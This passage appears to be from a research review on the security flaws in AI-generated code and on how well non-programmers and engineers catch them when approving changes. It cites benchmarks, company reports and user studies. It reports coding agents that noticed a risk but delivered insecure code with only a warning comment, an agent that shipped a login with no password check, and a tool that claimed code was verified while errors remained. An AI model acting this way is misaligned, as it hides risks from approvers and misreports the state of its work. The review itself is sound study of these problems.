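| Short request like a non-expert's, with GPT-5.6-Terra (baseline) | 25.7% |
| Same, asking for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Same, with security instructions installed in the agent | 11.9% |
| Same, asking for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Same, asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |
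| Baseline request, weaker model (Luna) | 39.5% |
| Baseline request, stronger model (Sol) | 26.2% |

Asking for production-ready code was the most effective request, more than halving the rate. It needs no technical knowledge, so a product manager could use it. The detailed request looks more professional but nearly doubled the rate, apparently because the agent followed the instructions literally and used less of its own judgment about security. People who cannot evaluate technical instructions should probably not copy them from elsewhere to make a prompt sound expert.

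None of these set-ups eliminated the flaws, and the same set-up could give a safe result on one run and an unsafe one on the next. Sun and colleagues likewise found that telling agents to be careful with existing code, or to follow security best practice, made them copy flaws less often but did not stop it.

In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent had identified the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway. It often left a warning, comment or recommendation instead of a fix. A security engineer might act on that, but an approver who doesn't open the file may never see a comment, and one who sees it may not know how serious the risk is.

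### Changes in companies and public projects

The figures so far mostly describe unedited AI output. In many organizations, a developer edits the code first and may correct the faults. Studies of actual code changes reflect this practice more closely, although the two most quoted are from companies that sell products to address such faults.

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares 320 open-source pull requests that AI helped to write with 150 that appeared to be entirely human work. The AI-assisted pull requests averaged 10.83 issues each, about 1.7 times the average of 6.45 in the human group. Logic and correctness problems were 75% more common in the AI-assisted group, and security issues were up to 2.74 times as common.

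CodeRabbit sells AI code review and classified the issues with its own system. That system counts inconsistent naming and formatting as issues, so "issue" is much broader than "defect". CodeRabbit identified AI involvement by the traces that tools leave, and says it can't guarantee that people alone wrote the other pull requests. Any AI-written changes in the human group would tend to make the reported difference smaller than the true one. The headline ratio compares issues per pull request, not per line, so if the AI changes were longer, their length alone would have produced more issues.

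Apiiro, which sells tools for finding and fixing security problems, studied tens of thousands of repositories and several thousand developers at Fortune 50 enterprises for *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025). It reports that by June 2025, AI-generated code was adding more than 10,000 new security findings a month, ten times as many as in December 2024. A finding could be a vulnerability in the code, a risky outside package, an exposed password or a badly configured cloud service.

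Higher output could account for part of this tenfold increase. Apiiro also found that developers using AI made three to four times as many commits as those who didn't, and more code brings more findings even if quality stays the same. For example, if 5 of a team's 100 monthly changes contain a vulnerability, a team that uses AI to make 400 changes at the same rate will produce 20. The company has four times as many vulnerabilities to deal with, but each change an approver reviews is no more likely to contain one. The amount of AI-generated code may also have grown between December and June, which would raise the total further. Apiiro's post gives no rate per change or per line, so readers can't tell how much of the increase came from more code and how much, if any, came from faultier code.

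This tenfold claim is easy to confuse with one in an earlier Apiiro post. *Faster code, greater risks* (Nussbaum, 2025) reported a tenfold increase in APIs (the points where programs exchange data) that lacked authorization and input validation.

The two companies disagree about ordinary defects. CodeRabbit found more logic errors in AI-written changes, while Apiiro found that logic bugs had fallen by more than 60% and simple syntax errors by 76%. They studied different projects and may have defined logic errors differently. There is currently no reliable general figure for how often AI-written changes contain non-security defects. The benchmark results suggest that it is now fairly uncommon for AI-written code not to work at all, but a maintainer might still reject code that passes its tests.

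Counting vulnerabilities per line accounts better for the volume of code. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, ran a static analysis tool before and after each commit and counted the new warnings. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for commits that a person and an agent wrote together and 0.12 for human-only commits.

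Jointly written code was therefore nearly as clean as human code, while vibe-coded work had problems at almost four times the human rate. This fits the idea that an involved developer catches problems but doesn't prove it, because people who vibe code may differ in skill from those who don't and may take on different projects. The absolute rates are low partly because static analysis would probably miss a flaw like the one on the invoice page.

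For every published vulnerability with an available fix, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* traces the lines that the fix changed to the commit that introduced them. It then checks that commit for an AI tool's signature and uses a language model to assess whether the commit caused the vulnerability. Among 46,831 advisories from May 2025 to March 24, 2026, it lists 78 vulnerabilities linked to AI tools and rates 43 of them as high or critical.

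The rate of less than 0.2% (78 of 46,831) is not meaningful. The researchers could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories, and Vibe Security Radar cannot detect AI tools that leave no signature or examine closed-source code, which is most of what companies write. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, said that an earlier count of 74 was a lower bound and not a ratio. Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, a heavily vibe-coded project with more than 300 security advisories, only about 20 of which the team could confidently link to AI. Zhao estimated that the real total was 5 to 10 times what the team detects.

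The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Growing use of AI tools, or more tools labeling code as AI-generated, would produce a similar rise even if the code were getting safer.

### Why the percentages don't line up

| Source | What it counts | Result for AI-written code | Result for human-written code |
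|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode, October 2026 | Test tasks | 38% contained a flaw | Not measured |
| Wu and colleagues | Harder test tasks from real vulnerabilities | 75% to 84% were insecure or did not work | Not measured |
| Deng and colleagues | Live applications | 91% had at least one vulnerability | Not measured |
| CodeRabbit | Issues per pull request | 10.83 | 6.45 |
| Apiiro | Security findings per month | More than 10,000, up tenfold in six months | No separate total |
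| *SWE-chat* | Scanner warnings per 1,000 lines | 0.47 if vibe-coded | 0.12 |
| Georgia Tech SSLab | Published vulnerabilities linked to AI tools | 78 | Not measured |

These numbers aren't interchangeable. Veracode's 38% applies to tasks where a particular mistake is easy to make. A pull request that adds a login page may contain several such tasks, while a typical one that changes a button's color contains none. The 91% applies to whole applications, so it rises as applications do more. In Deng and colleagues' sample, applications with more than 20,000 lines averaged 12 vulnerabilities, compared with 2 for the smallest, although the small ones had more per line.

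Only CodeRabbit and *SWE-chat* compared rates for AI-written and human-written code, and both found that AI did worse. Neither randomly assigned the work, so the difference may partly reflect who uses AI and for what. The commercial interests also all favor high estimates. Veracode, CodeRabbit and Apiiro sell products that find these faults, and Checkmarx paid for Kabanov's study, which is a reason to be careful with the multiples they report. Wu and colleagues are not fully independent either, since some work in Alibaba's cloud security unit. But Sun and colleagues, who all work at the university ETH Zurich, also found that agents often write insecure code in projects that already contain similar flaws.

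An approver can usually accept a small edit to text or layout, which is probably safe. In changes that handle logins, personal data, payments or uploaded files, AI still makes serious mistakes often enough that someone competent should check for them.

### Flaws that a demonstration hides

The flaws that AI handles worst are also hard to notice in a preview. Wu and colleagues grouped their tasks by type of weakness and pooled the results of all six agents. The code was both working and secure in 34% of results for memory safety (not reading or writing outside the space the program has reserved), 18% for access control, and 0.7% for information exposure (revealing data the program should withhold).

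Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by whether the code itself contains the information needed to make it secure. A programmer can see from the code that a list has ten entries and that the program must not read an eleventh. But the rule for which customers may see which invoices is company policy and isn't in the code, so an agent that isn't given the policy has to think about how people will use and attack the finished system. The general reminder to write secure code barely improved the results for information exposure, probably because it doesn't specify what to withhold.

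Veracode's four types of flaw don't include access control, so the best-known failure rate for AI-written code doesn't cover the fault on the invoice page. CodeRabbit does cover this kind of fault, called an insecure object reference, and names it as one of the most prominent security problems in AI-written changes. Apiiro found fewer simple errors but a 322% rise in privilege escalation paths, which let users gain powers they shouldn't have.

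In Deng and colleagues' audit, 77% of the access-control flaws were in the server code, which a visitor to the site never sees. One agent added an access-key check to a new part of an application but left 11 older functions without it. Every feature would still have worked in a demonstration, because the missing check only matters when someone without a key makes a request.

In another application, the agent built a sign-in page that looked up the user by email address and never checked the password. According to a comment in the code, which ended "For now, just log them in," the check would come later. The application went live without it. Anyone testing the page with their own email address and password would have signed in successfully.

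## Can someone who does not program tell when AI-written code is wrong?

People who don't program can find some faults in AI-written software, mostly ones that show on the screen and contradict what they expected. They are much less reliable at noticing when something is missing, even in their own field. The evidence is thin, and the most direct study involved 28 people.

### Marketers judging an AI's analysis

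In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight data analyses that an AI had carried out by writing and running code. None had worked as a programmer or data scientist, but all used marketing data at work at least once a month. The analyses covered 27 weeks of sales and marketing figures for a hypothetical TV company.

The participants read a plain-language explanation of the code's method and results, not the code itself. Virk and Liu had reviewed the explanation by hand and corrected it where it didn't match the code. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. Few people who approve AI-written code at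 work get an accurate explanation, a warning and a reward for finding faults.

Each analysis had at least one flaw. These are some of them:

| What the AI had to do | Flaw | Knowledge that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the settings that maximize sales | Treats a competitor's online advertising as something the company can adjust | Marketing |
| Estimate the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tests only $1,000 | Statistics, or general critical thinking |
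| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignores holidays | Marketing |
| Measure the effect of more promotions | Assumes that every extra promotion adds the same amount | Statistics or marketing |

Participants did not find any flaw consistently. Many flaws were found by only one person, and all ten participants missed some of those that Virk and Liu call safety-critical, meaning that they could lead directly to a bad decision. The participants could handle some technical material, since 72% of the 79 flaws they identified involved it. But some of their objections were wrong. One manager wanted to use more of the data for testing a model than for building it, the reverse of normal practice.

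Automation bias is a poor explanation for these results, because the participants knew the AI was unreliable and had a financial reason to prove it wrong.

### Why knowing the business did not help

The flaw about holidays is the most revealing because participants needed no statistics to spot it. Marketers know that holidays affect sales, yet most participants did not notice that the AI had left holidays out.

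Suppose, as an invented example, that TV sales jump in the last week of November, when the company is also running more promotions. An AI that looks only at the dataset will probably credit the promotions. A reader who checks its explanation sentence by sentence may find nothing wrong, because sales did rise, promotions did rise, and the two do tend to move together. To object, the reader has to ask what else happened that week, and an explanation about variables and correlations doesn't prompt that question. Any of the marketers could have answered that it was the week of Black Friday.

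Virk and Liu attribute the difficulty to applying familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar technical setting. They also noticed that participants flagged explicit mistakes more often than omissions. In another task, the AI looked for the best level of each sales driver, such as advertising, but considered only levels the company had already tried. Nobody pointed out that this ruled out the obvious option of spending more than ever before. The example is a little unfair to the participants, since the task asked for "reasonable ranges" and past values are arguably reasonable.

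The fault on the invoice page is also an omission. The product manager knows that customers must not see each other's invoices, just as the marketers knew about holidays.

### Clearer steps and listed alternatives

Virk and Liu then ran a second survey of 18 people to test two ways of making the AI's choices easier to question. One version of each explanation broke the method into separate steps. The other also listed two alternatives to each step.

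Separate steps made a substantial difference for only one flaw, the single price of $1,000. With them, 8 of 9 people noticed it, compared with 5 of 10 in the first survey. In groups this small, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The second survey also used newly generated explanations, so the layout was not the only change.

Adding the alternatives brought detection of the same flaw back down to 4 of 9. But on four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws. Most of those flaws were unrelated to the alternatives, so Virk and Liu suspect that the lists simply made people think harder. Two participants complained that the lists were too technical. Learning that R-squared was also available doesn't much help someone who doesn't know what mean squared error is.

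People varied in how well they used the alternatives, and neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained the difference. If this holds more widely, a company can't find its best non-expert approvers by picking the most senior people.

The study has other limits besides its size. The AI was Llama-3.1-70B, which is far behind current models. This matters less because Virk and Liu were testing the readers, not the AI, but today's models probably make fewer and subtler mistakes. The participants judged explanations of data analyses, whereas the product manager judges a working web page. Virk and Liu also did not give the tasks to any data scientists, so it is unclear how much better an expert would have done.

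### What a preview can settle

An approver can try out a working page, and app-building platforms are designed around this. Replit, for example, shows a live preview and hides the code by default, according to *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025).

Trying the product can be a good way to find errors. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows a primary-school teacher with no software development background who wrote a specification, had Google's tool build the app, tested it and got its bugs corrected. The tool made significant mistakes, but the study concludes that non-programmers who use it well can get the apps they need without expert help. A later case study, *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026), turns this kind of testing into a step-by-step procedure and makes a similar case. There,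 the tool reported at every round that the code was verified, while still making errors. Each study describes a single app, so neither shows how often non-programmers succeed.

The product manager can compare the amounts on the invoice page with the billing records, check what a customer with no invoices sees, and open the page on a phone. These checks test whether the page does what the manager requested. The manager may well be better at them than an engineer, who might not know how the company displays a refund.

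The preview is much less use for conditions that it doesn't reproduce:

- **Another user.** The manager sees only the test customer's invoices and has no reason to request someone else's. Access-control flaws like this one were the commonest type in Deng and colleagues' audit.
- **Load.** The preview has one visitor and three invoices. If the server fetches every invoice in the database and then picks out the right three, the page will seem fast until thousands of customers open it on billing day.
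- **Hostile input.** To test a search box, the manager types "March". An attacker types a database command.

Even faults that show in a preview are easy to miss. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) describe "silent behavioral failures", in which an app runs and looks right but doesn't do what it appears to do. For example, a shopper enters a promotional code and the page shows "Discount applied!", but the total doesn't change. They had three AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.7 and the platform Lovable, build four apps each over four rounds of requests. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and every system.

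Some of those failures appear only after a particular action. All three photo galleries stored a user's favorites by position, so reloading the page could attach them to different photos. Others appear only after a later change. After a request to let several speakers share a slot in a scheduling app, all three systems dropped the earlier rule that each speaker could have only one slot. A user who had tested that rule in the first round would have noticed only by testing it again.

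People who can program also rely heavily on what they see. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 506 accounts from researchers who write code, each describing one task they had done with AI. In 53% of the accounts, the researcher checked the code by running it. Only 2.8% mentioned automated tests, and 2.0% mentioned asking someone else to look at it. One researcher described an AI-made chart as "literally visually validated". The researchers' confidence in their own judgment was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves, so an approver's confidence is probably weak evidence that the code is sound.

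### Could a better explanation close the gap?

One way to help approvers who can't read code is to translate it for them. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for this. Its system turns Python code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so the result leaves out much less than an ordinary AI summary might. The system then highlights lines that may not match the request and prompts the user with questions about them.

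Two experienced programmers examined the faults in code from two AI models and judged that about 82% were visible in the English version. On two sets of test tasks, between 29% and 73% of programs passed every check without the system, depending on the model and the tasks. With the system, between 65% and 94% passed.

Those gains, however, come from tests in which a language model played the user and could refer to the correct solution. Yuan and colleagues also ran a trial with eight real people, four of whom had little programming experience, and got results in the same range. This is encouraging, but four people are too few to show what non-programmers in general can do. Also, programmers decided that the faults were visible in English, and a non-programmer might not have seen them. Answering the questions takes time as well. Using GPT-5.4, the system asked about nine questions per ordinary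 task and 86 per task on a set of difficult finance problems. About a third of the questions on ordinary tasks led to no change in the code.

Translating the code into English might not expose the fault on the invoice page. An accurate translation of the faulty instruction would be something like "Find the invoice whose number is in the web address and show it." That is clear and sounds like what the manager asked for. The manager would have to notice the missing condition, that only the owner may open an invoice, and Virk and Liu's participants were bad at noticing omissions. The system might not highlight the line either, because it compares the code with the manager's request, which also left out the condition. Many of the failures that remained in Yuan and colleagues' tests involved requirements that the request had not mentioned.

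Asking approvers how the software should behave seems more promising than explaining the code to them. Almost any manager would correctly answer a prompt from a tool such as "Should a customer be able to open any invoice by its number?" But the tool would have to select that question, so the approver would be relying on the tool to identify what needs checking.

Explanations can also make people's judgment worse. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written statements of what a piece of code should guarantee. Explanations did not help overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgments than good ones, and to more confidence than no explanation. Non-programmers have even less knowledge to check an explanation against.

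Another approach is to let people state their expectations by pointing at the page. In FlowCheck, built by Vir and colleagues, a user can click on the "Apply" button and then on the total, for example, to say that the first should change the second. The program then checks whether the code makes that happen. It caught all 30 faults that the researchers had planted in four apps, while the best AI model found 26. The researchers had written the expectations themselves and chosen faults that broke them, so the result shows that the checking works once someone has stated the right rule. They have not yet tested it with vibe coders. FlowCheck also can't fully check pages built with React or Vue, two popular web frameworks, and its rules can't refer to a second customer.

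A little training in programming may not be enough to make AI-generated code readable. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners struggled to understand such code and often found its style unfamiliar. Training may still help in other ways. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), 100 students built small web apps by prompting, without seeing the code. Students who knew more computer science produced better apps (a correlation of 0.39), and the link remained after allowing for general reasoning ability. Writing skill had a somewhat weaker correlation, at 0.29. The researchers graded the apps and not the students' ability to notice faults, but the better students may have known better what to ask for and what to test.

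### Knowing that AI makes mistakes

Non-programmers seem to know that AI-written code can be faulty. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups had similar opinions of the code and tended to agree that it is often flawed. When something went wrong, the non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of debugging, and more likely to give up because they couldn't understand the code.

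In Fawzy and colleagues' study, about 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it. The only people who said they never check were non-developers. The differences between groups disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much people coded and how long they had used the tools, and people who spent more hours coding without AI tended to check more often. Practice therefore seems to matter more than job title, although the data are self-reported. Professionals may also take "checking" to mean reading the code, while people who can't read code may take it to mean clicking through the preview.

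Of the non-developers, 28% used vibe coding for work. A company that warns these workers about AI mistakes mostly repeats what they already believe.

### What nobody in these studies measured

None of these researchers observed non-programmers approving real changes at work. Employees might do better than the marketers, because they know their own company's products and can ask a colleague. They might also do worse, because approving a change is one small task in a busy day and nobody pays them to find faults.

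The studies also provide little evidence about false alarms. Every analysis that Virk and Liu used was flawed, so a participant who distrusted everything would have been right each time, but an approver who rejects every change at work is useless. A better experiment would give non-programmers and engineers the same mixture of sound and faulty changes, and record what each group accepts and rejects and when it asks for help. Asking for help may matter most to a company, because a product manager who can't judge the invoice page but knows to call an engineer is a much smaller risk than one who approves it.

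## Do trained reviewers do better, and how much does automation bias explain?

Unlike the product manager, an engineer who reviews the invoice page can read the faulty database instruction, but they may well miss the fault anyway. In experiments from before coding agents were common, professional developers overlooked well-known vulnerabilities in short pieces of human-written code, so automation bias can't explain everything that reviewers miss today. It probably explains some of it, but the evidence is stronger for more ordinary causes, such as complicated code and reviewers not thinking about security.

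### What reviewers miss in human-written code

For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. The researchers did not mention security. In one version, the code put user input directly into a database command, which allows SQL injection. In the other, it accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and let them look again. Many who had missed it then found it, but 60 of the 146 (41%) still did not.

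Participants found the SQL injection much more easily than the negative-number flaw, although the two have the same root cause and similar fixes. Textbooks cover SQL injection, and developers learn to recognize code that allows it. The missing ownership check on the invoice page is probably closer to the negative-number flaw, because `WHERE id = 1041` looks like ordinary code.

The improvement after the warning suggests that many reviewers have the knowledge but don't use it. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested this with 150 participants, 65% of whom reviewed code every day. One group was asked only to review a code change, while another was also told to look for security problems. The second group was eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities, which were an error message that revealed internal information and an unsafe encryption method. Two more groups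 got the same instructions plus a security checklist. One checklist was short and covered exactly the flaws in this change, but neither significantly improved on the instructions alone.

Ordinary code reviews seldom focus on security. Braz and colleagues (2021) cite a finding that only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned potential security flaws.

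Both experiments took place online, with unfamiliar code and nothing at stake. A reviewer who has worked on the same billing system for years might do better. But the participants didn't have a dozen other changes waiting for review, a pressure that might make reviewers at work less careful.

### How much experience helps

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, studied what programming experience adds when an AI is available. They hired developers through the freelance platform Upwork to write the code for registration, login, and adding and deleting links in a small web application. One group worked without AI, one with the free version of Google's Gemini, and one with the paid version. Each group had 53 people after the researchers excluded those who broke the rules on AI use. The researchers told everyone to pay attention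 to security. They then checked each working solution for five protections.

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working solutions | 47 | 41 | 50 |
| Average protections, out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Stored passwords insecurely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Open to SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Open to cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The overall scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The comparison between the paid version and no AI came close (p = 0.065 after adjustment, where the usual threshold is 0.05), so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of Gemini. If anything, the developers who used Gemini wrote slightly safer code, mainly because they stored passwords better. Nearly everyone in all three groups left the application open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a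 request the user never intended.

Experience had a significant but small effect. In Jost and colleagues' paper, one standard deviation of programming experience (about five years) multiplied the odds of a solution having a given protection by 1.43 according to the text, but by 1.23 according to the results table. The average solution had 41% of the five protections. Five more years of experience would raise that to between 46% and 50%, a gain of less than half a protection. The correlation between experience and score was only 0.2.

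Developers with security experience did no better than those without it. They averaged 1.95 protections, compared with 2.20 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jost and colleagues suspect overconfidence. The category was also very broad, since a single security course was enough to qualify.

These developers were writing code, not reviewing someone else's, but the two overlap with an AI assistant because developers have to decide which suggestions to accept. Gemini's users said they adopted about 57% of its suggestions on average. One of them could program but was still a non-expert approver of the code for a login page, and trusted it because they were "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations" to tell whether it was insecure.

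Older experiments with weaker models had mixed results on whether AI makes code less secure. In a study of 47 students and professionals, Perry and colleagues (2023) found that those who had an assistant based on OpenAI's early Codex model wrote less secure code than those who didn't, and were more likely to believe it was secure. Jost and colleagues also describe two studies with milder results. Sandoval and colleagues found little or no increase in security bugs among 58 students with AI help. Asare and colleagues, with 25 participants, found that those using GitHub Copilot wrote more secure solutions to the harder of two problems. These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models are so old, but the gap between people's confidence in the code and its security has persisted.

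### Confident developers, insecure code

In all three groups of the Gemini experiment, developers rated the security of their own solutions between 5.2 and 5.5 out of 7 on average, but the solutions had about two of the five protections. The group without AI was nearly as confident as the others, so the AI doesn't seem to have caused the overconfidence.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch among 44 professional developers. Each developer did two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without. One task was to open a secure connection to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission to read a Gmail inbox. The researchers told the developers in advance that security would be assessed.

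None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For example, nobody's code for the first task checked that the certificate it received belonged to the intended server. "Fully secure" was a demanding standard, since the inbox task alone had six possible mistakes. Even so, the developers recognized that their code was insecure in only 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it. Those numbers are too small to show that Copilot made them less aware of insecure code.

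With Copilot, the share of working solutions on the harder task rose from 45% to 91%, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. The code was therefore more likely to pass a demonstration, but it was not much safer.

Only two of the 44 deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked it to review the finished code from a security perspective, received several recommendations, and ended the task without acting on the one about storing credentials. The other told Copilot that it was a security expert. The code in Copilot's first answer still accepted any server's certificate, and Copilot corrected this only after the developer asked it to double-check.

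Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them work with an AI coding tool. The tasks did not mention security, but the interview had just covered it at length. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, though a later passage in the paper gives the number who didn't as 12. Only two noticed a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out.

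One of those two developers immediately spotted a flaw almost identical to the one on the invoice page. The task was to let users update their profiles, and the AI's code took the user's identity from the request, which the user controls, so anyone could have changed anyone else's profile. Five others did the same task without raising a security problem themselves, although the AI may not have written the same flaw for each of them. The other developer who did well asked the AI whether any security concerns remained and learned of a risk they hadn't considered.

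Years in the profession did not predict who noticed a problem, but this is only weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because no participant had more than five years of it. Several participants had expressed sensible worries about AI-written code minutes earlier, yet one admitted, "I become lazy with AI tools". That sounds like automation bias, but no comparison group worked without AI, so it is unclear how much the developers would have checked otherwise.

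### Does an "AI" label make reviewers less careful?

If reviewers trust machines too much, they should accept more bad code when they believe a machine wrote it. Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this with 385 participants in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. Each participant reviewed a code change and accepted or rejected a suggested revision to it. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the label credited the revision to a person or an AI, and they took account of whether the revision was correct.

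Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and it did not clearly change the effect of complexity. This does not prove that the label has no effect, but the experiment is one of the larger ones on code review, and it counts against the idea that reviewers are lenient because the author is an AI. Singh and colleagues had expected people to rely more on whatever suggestion was available when the code was difficult. Their results fit that explanation, under which a suggestion from a colleague would have much the same effect.

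The experiment can't rule out automation bias in a broader sense, because everyone received a suggested revision and no group worked without one. People may check less whenever they have a ready answer, and AI has made ready answers far more common.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) measured attention more directly in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. They tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations reviewing four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labeled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for only some participants.

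Participants spent longer looking at the labeled passages. The difference was negligible for very short or simple passages, about 5 seconds (33%) for one of six lines, and about 15 seconds (60%) for one of 25 lines. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of the same length as before, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as a sign that they read no more closely. Many participants believed they had been more thorough. Part of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt that had supposedly produced it, since the label included that prompt and 14 participants used it.

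Reviewers could also understate how much attention they paid. One test manager expected fewer logical errors from AI than from people, and reported paying little attention to AI-labeled code when short of time, but the eye tracker recorded more time on the labeled passages. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not measure who found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

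These experiments don't support the popular claim that reviewers approve AI-written code faster than human-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, summarize two other studies that suggest the opposite. In one, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author, although the machine was an automated repair tool that predated today's AI models. The other analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through more rounds of review on AI-generated code. An AI-written change can still reach production sooner because nobody reviews it, as with many of the open-source changes that Duma and colleagues counted.

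Experiments with labels also can't detect an effect of the code itself, because they show people the same code under different labels. Real AI-written changes often look tidy and come with a confidently worded summary and passing tests, any of which might reassure a reviewer more than the word "AI" would. Of the 158 practitioners who told Rahman and colleagues why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 29% described code that looks right but contains hidden errors.

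### When correcting takes more work than accepting

Some of the best evidence that people lean on AI suggestions comes from a task unrelated to code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers saw ten tables and could accept each figure or flag it as wrong. Some also had to type the correct figure whenever they flagged one.

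That small extra step made people correct fewer figures and accept more wrong ones. Offering a bonus for accuracy didn't help. According to the published version of *Bias in the Loop*, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong also made no meaningful difference, which is surprising if trust in a machine grows with its early record. The best predictor of performance was the workers' attitude to AI. Skeptics caught more errors, and people who favored automation accepted more of them.

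Automation bias would explain the link with attitudes, but Beck and colleagues measured attitudes without changing them, so the skeptics may have differed in some other way that explains their results. A simpler explanation for the effect of the typing is that people avoid work. Participants might have been equally lenient toward figures extracted by a colleague, but the study had no such group for comparison.

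Code review has the same imbalance. An engineer with a vague doubt about the invoice page can approve it in two clicks. To request changes, they have to work out what is wrong, explain it, and check the page again after the agent revises it. If the result carries over to code, this imbalance favors approval whether a person or an AI wrote the change, and would do so most strongly when the reviewer can't yet say what the problem is.

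### Why cautious reviewers still approve faulty code

Reviewers describe themselves as quite strict with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking each the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. Of these practitioners, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
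| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| **If part of the change remains uncertain:** | | |
| Block approval until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence first | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

These are questionnaire answers, and people may not behave as they say they do. Asking about human and AI authors side by side may also encourage respondents to report a difference. But they were free to report none, and about 35% said they trusted AI-written changes at least as much as human-written ones. The wording alone is unlikely to explain the large shift among the rest.

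Reviewers could give these answers and still accept a lot of faulty code. The blocking figures apply only to changes that a reviewer is already unsure about. Rahman and colleagues asked about a part of a change that was probably not wrong but that the reviewer couldn't verify in the time available. An engineer who reads the invoice page's database instruction and finds it clear isn't unsure, so a strict policy of blocking uncertain changes doesn't apply.

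Suppose 100 AI-written changes each lack an ownership check, and reviewers feel unsure about 10 of them. If they block 44% of those 10 and approve the rest, they stop about four faulty changes. At the 19% rate for human-written code, they would stop about two. These reviewers are more than twice as strict with AI-written code, but they still approve about 96 of the 100 faulty changes. The figure of 10 is invented, but the experiments with human-written code suggest that reviewers often see nothing to be unsure about.

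The extra caution may also go into checks that miss the fault. Respondents used about as many ways of verifying AI-written code as human-written code (2.9 on average, compared with 3.0), but they favored different ones. For AI-written code, 65% run or inspect the tests, compared with 52% for human-written code, but the invoice page passes its tests. More than half said they approve an AI-written change once they can reason through all the critical cases. That standard is demanding, but it only covers the cases they think of. A reviewer who doesn't think of a customer editing the web address can check every other case carefully and still approve the page.

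### Telling the causes apart

Bad approvals look the same in the records, whatever caused them. The best way to tell the causes apart is to ask what would have made the engineer notice the missing ownership check.

| Cause | What would have changed the result |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | The same change without the AI's suggestion or assurances |
| Overload | Fewer changes in the queue, or a smaller one |
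| Complexity | The same function in simpler code |
| Not thinking about security | A request to look for security problems |
| Lack of knowledge | Learning about the flaw, or help from someone who knows it |

By this test, the last two causes explain many of the missed vulnerabilities in Braz and colleagues' experiments. A warning helped some reviewers find the flaw, so they must already have had the knowledge. Sixty still couldn't find it, and some of them probably didn't know what to look for. Singh and colleagues provide good evidence that complexity has an effect. All of these effects can also occur when a person wrote the code.

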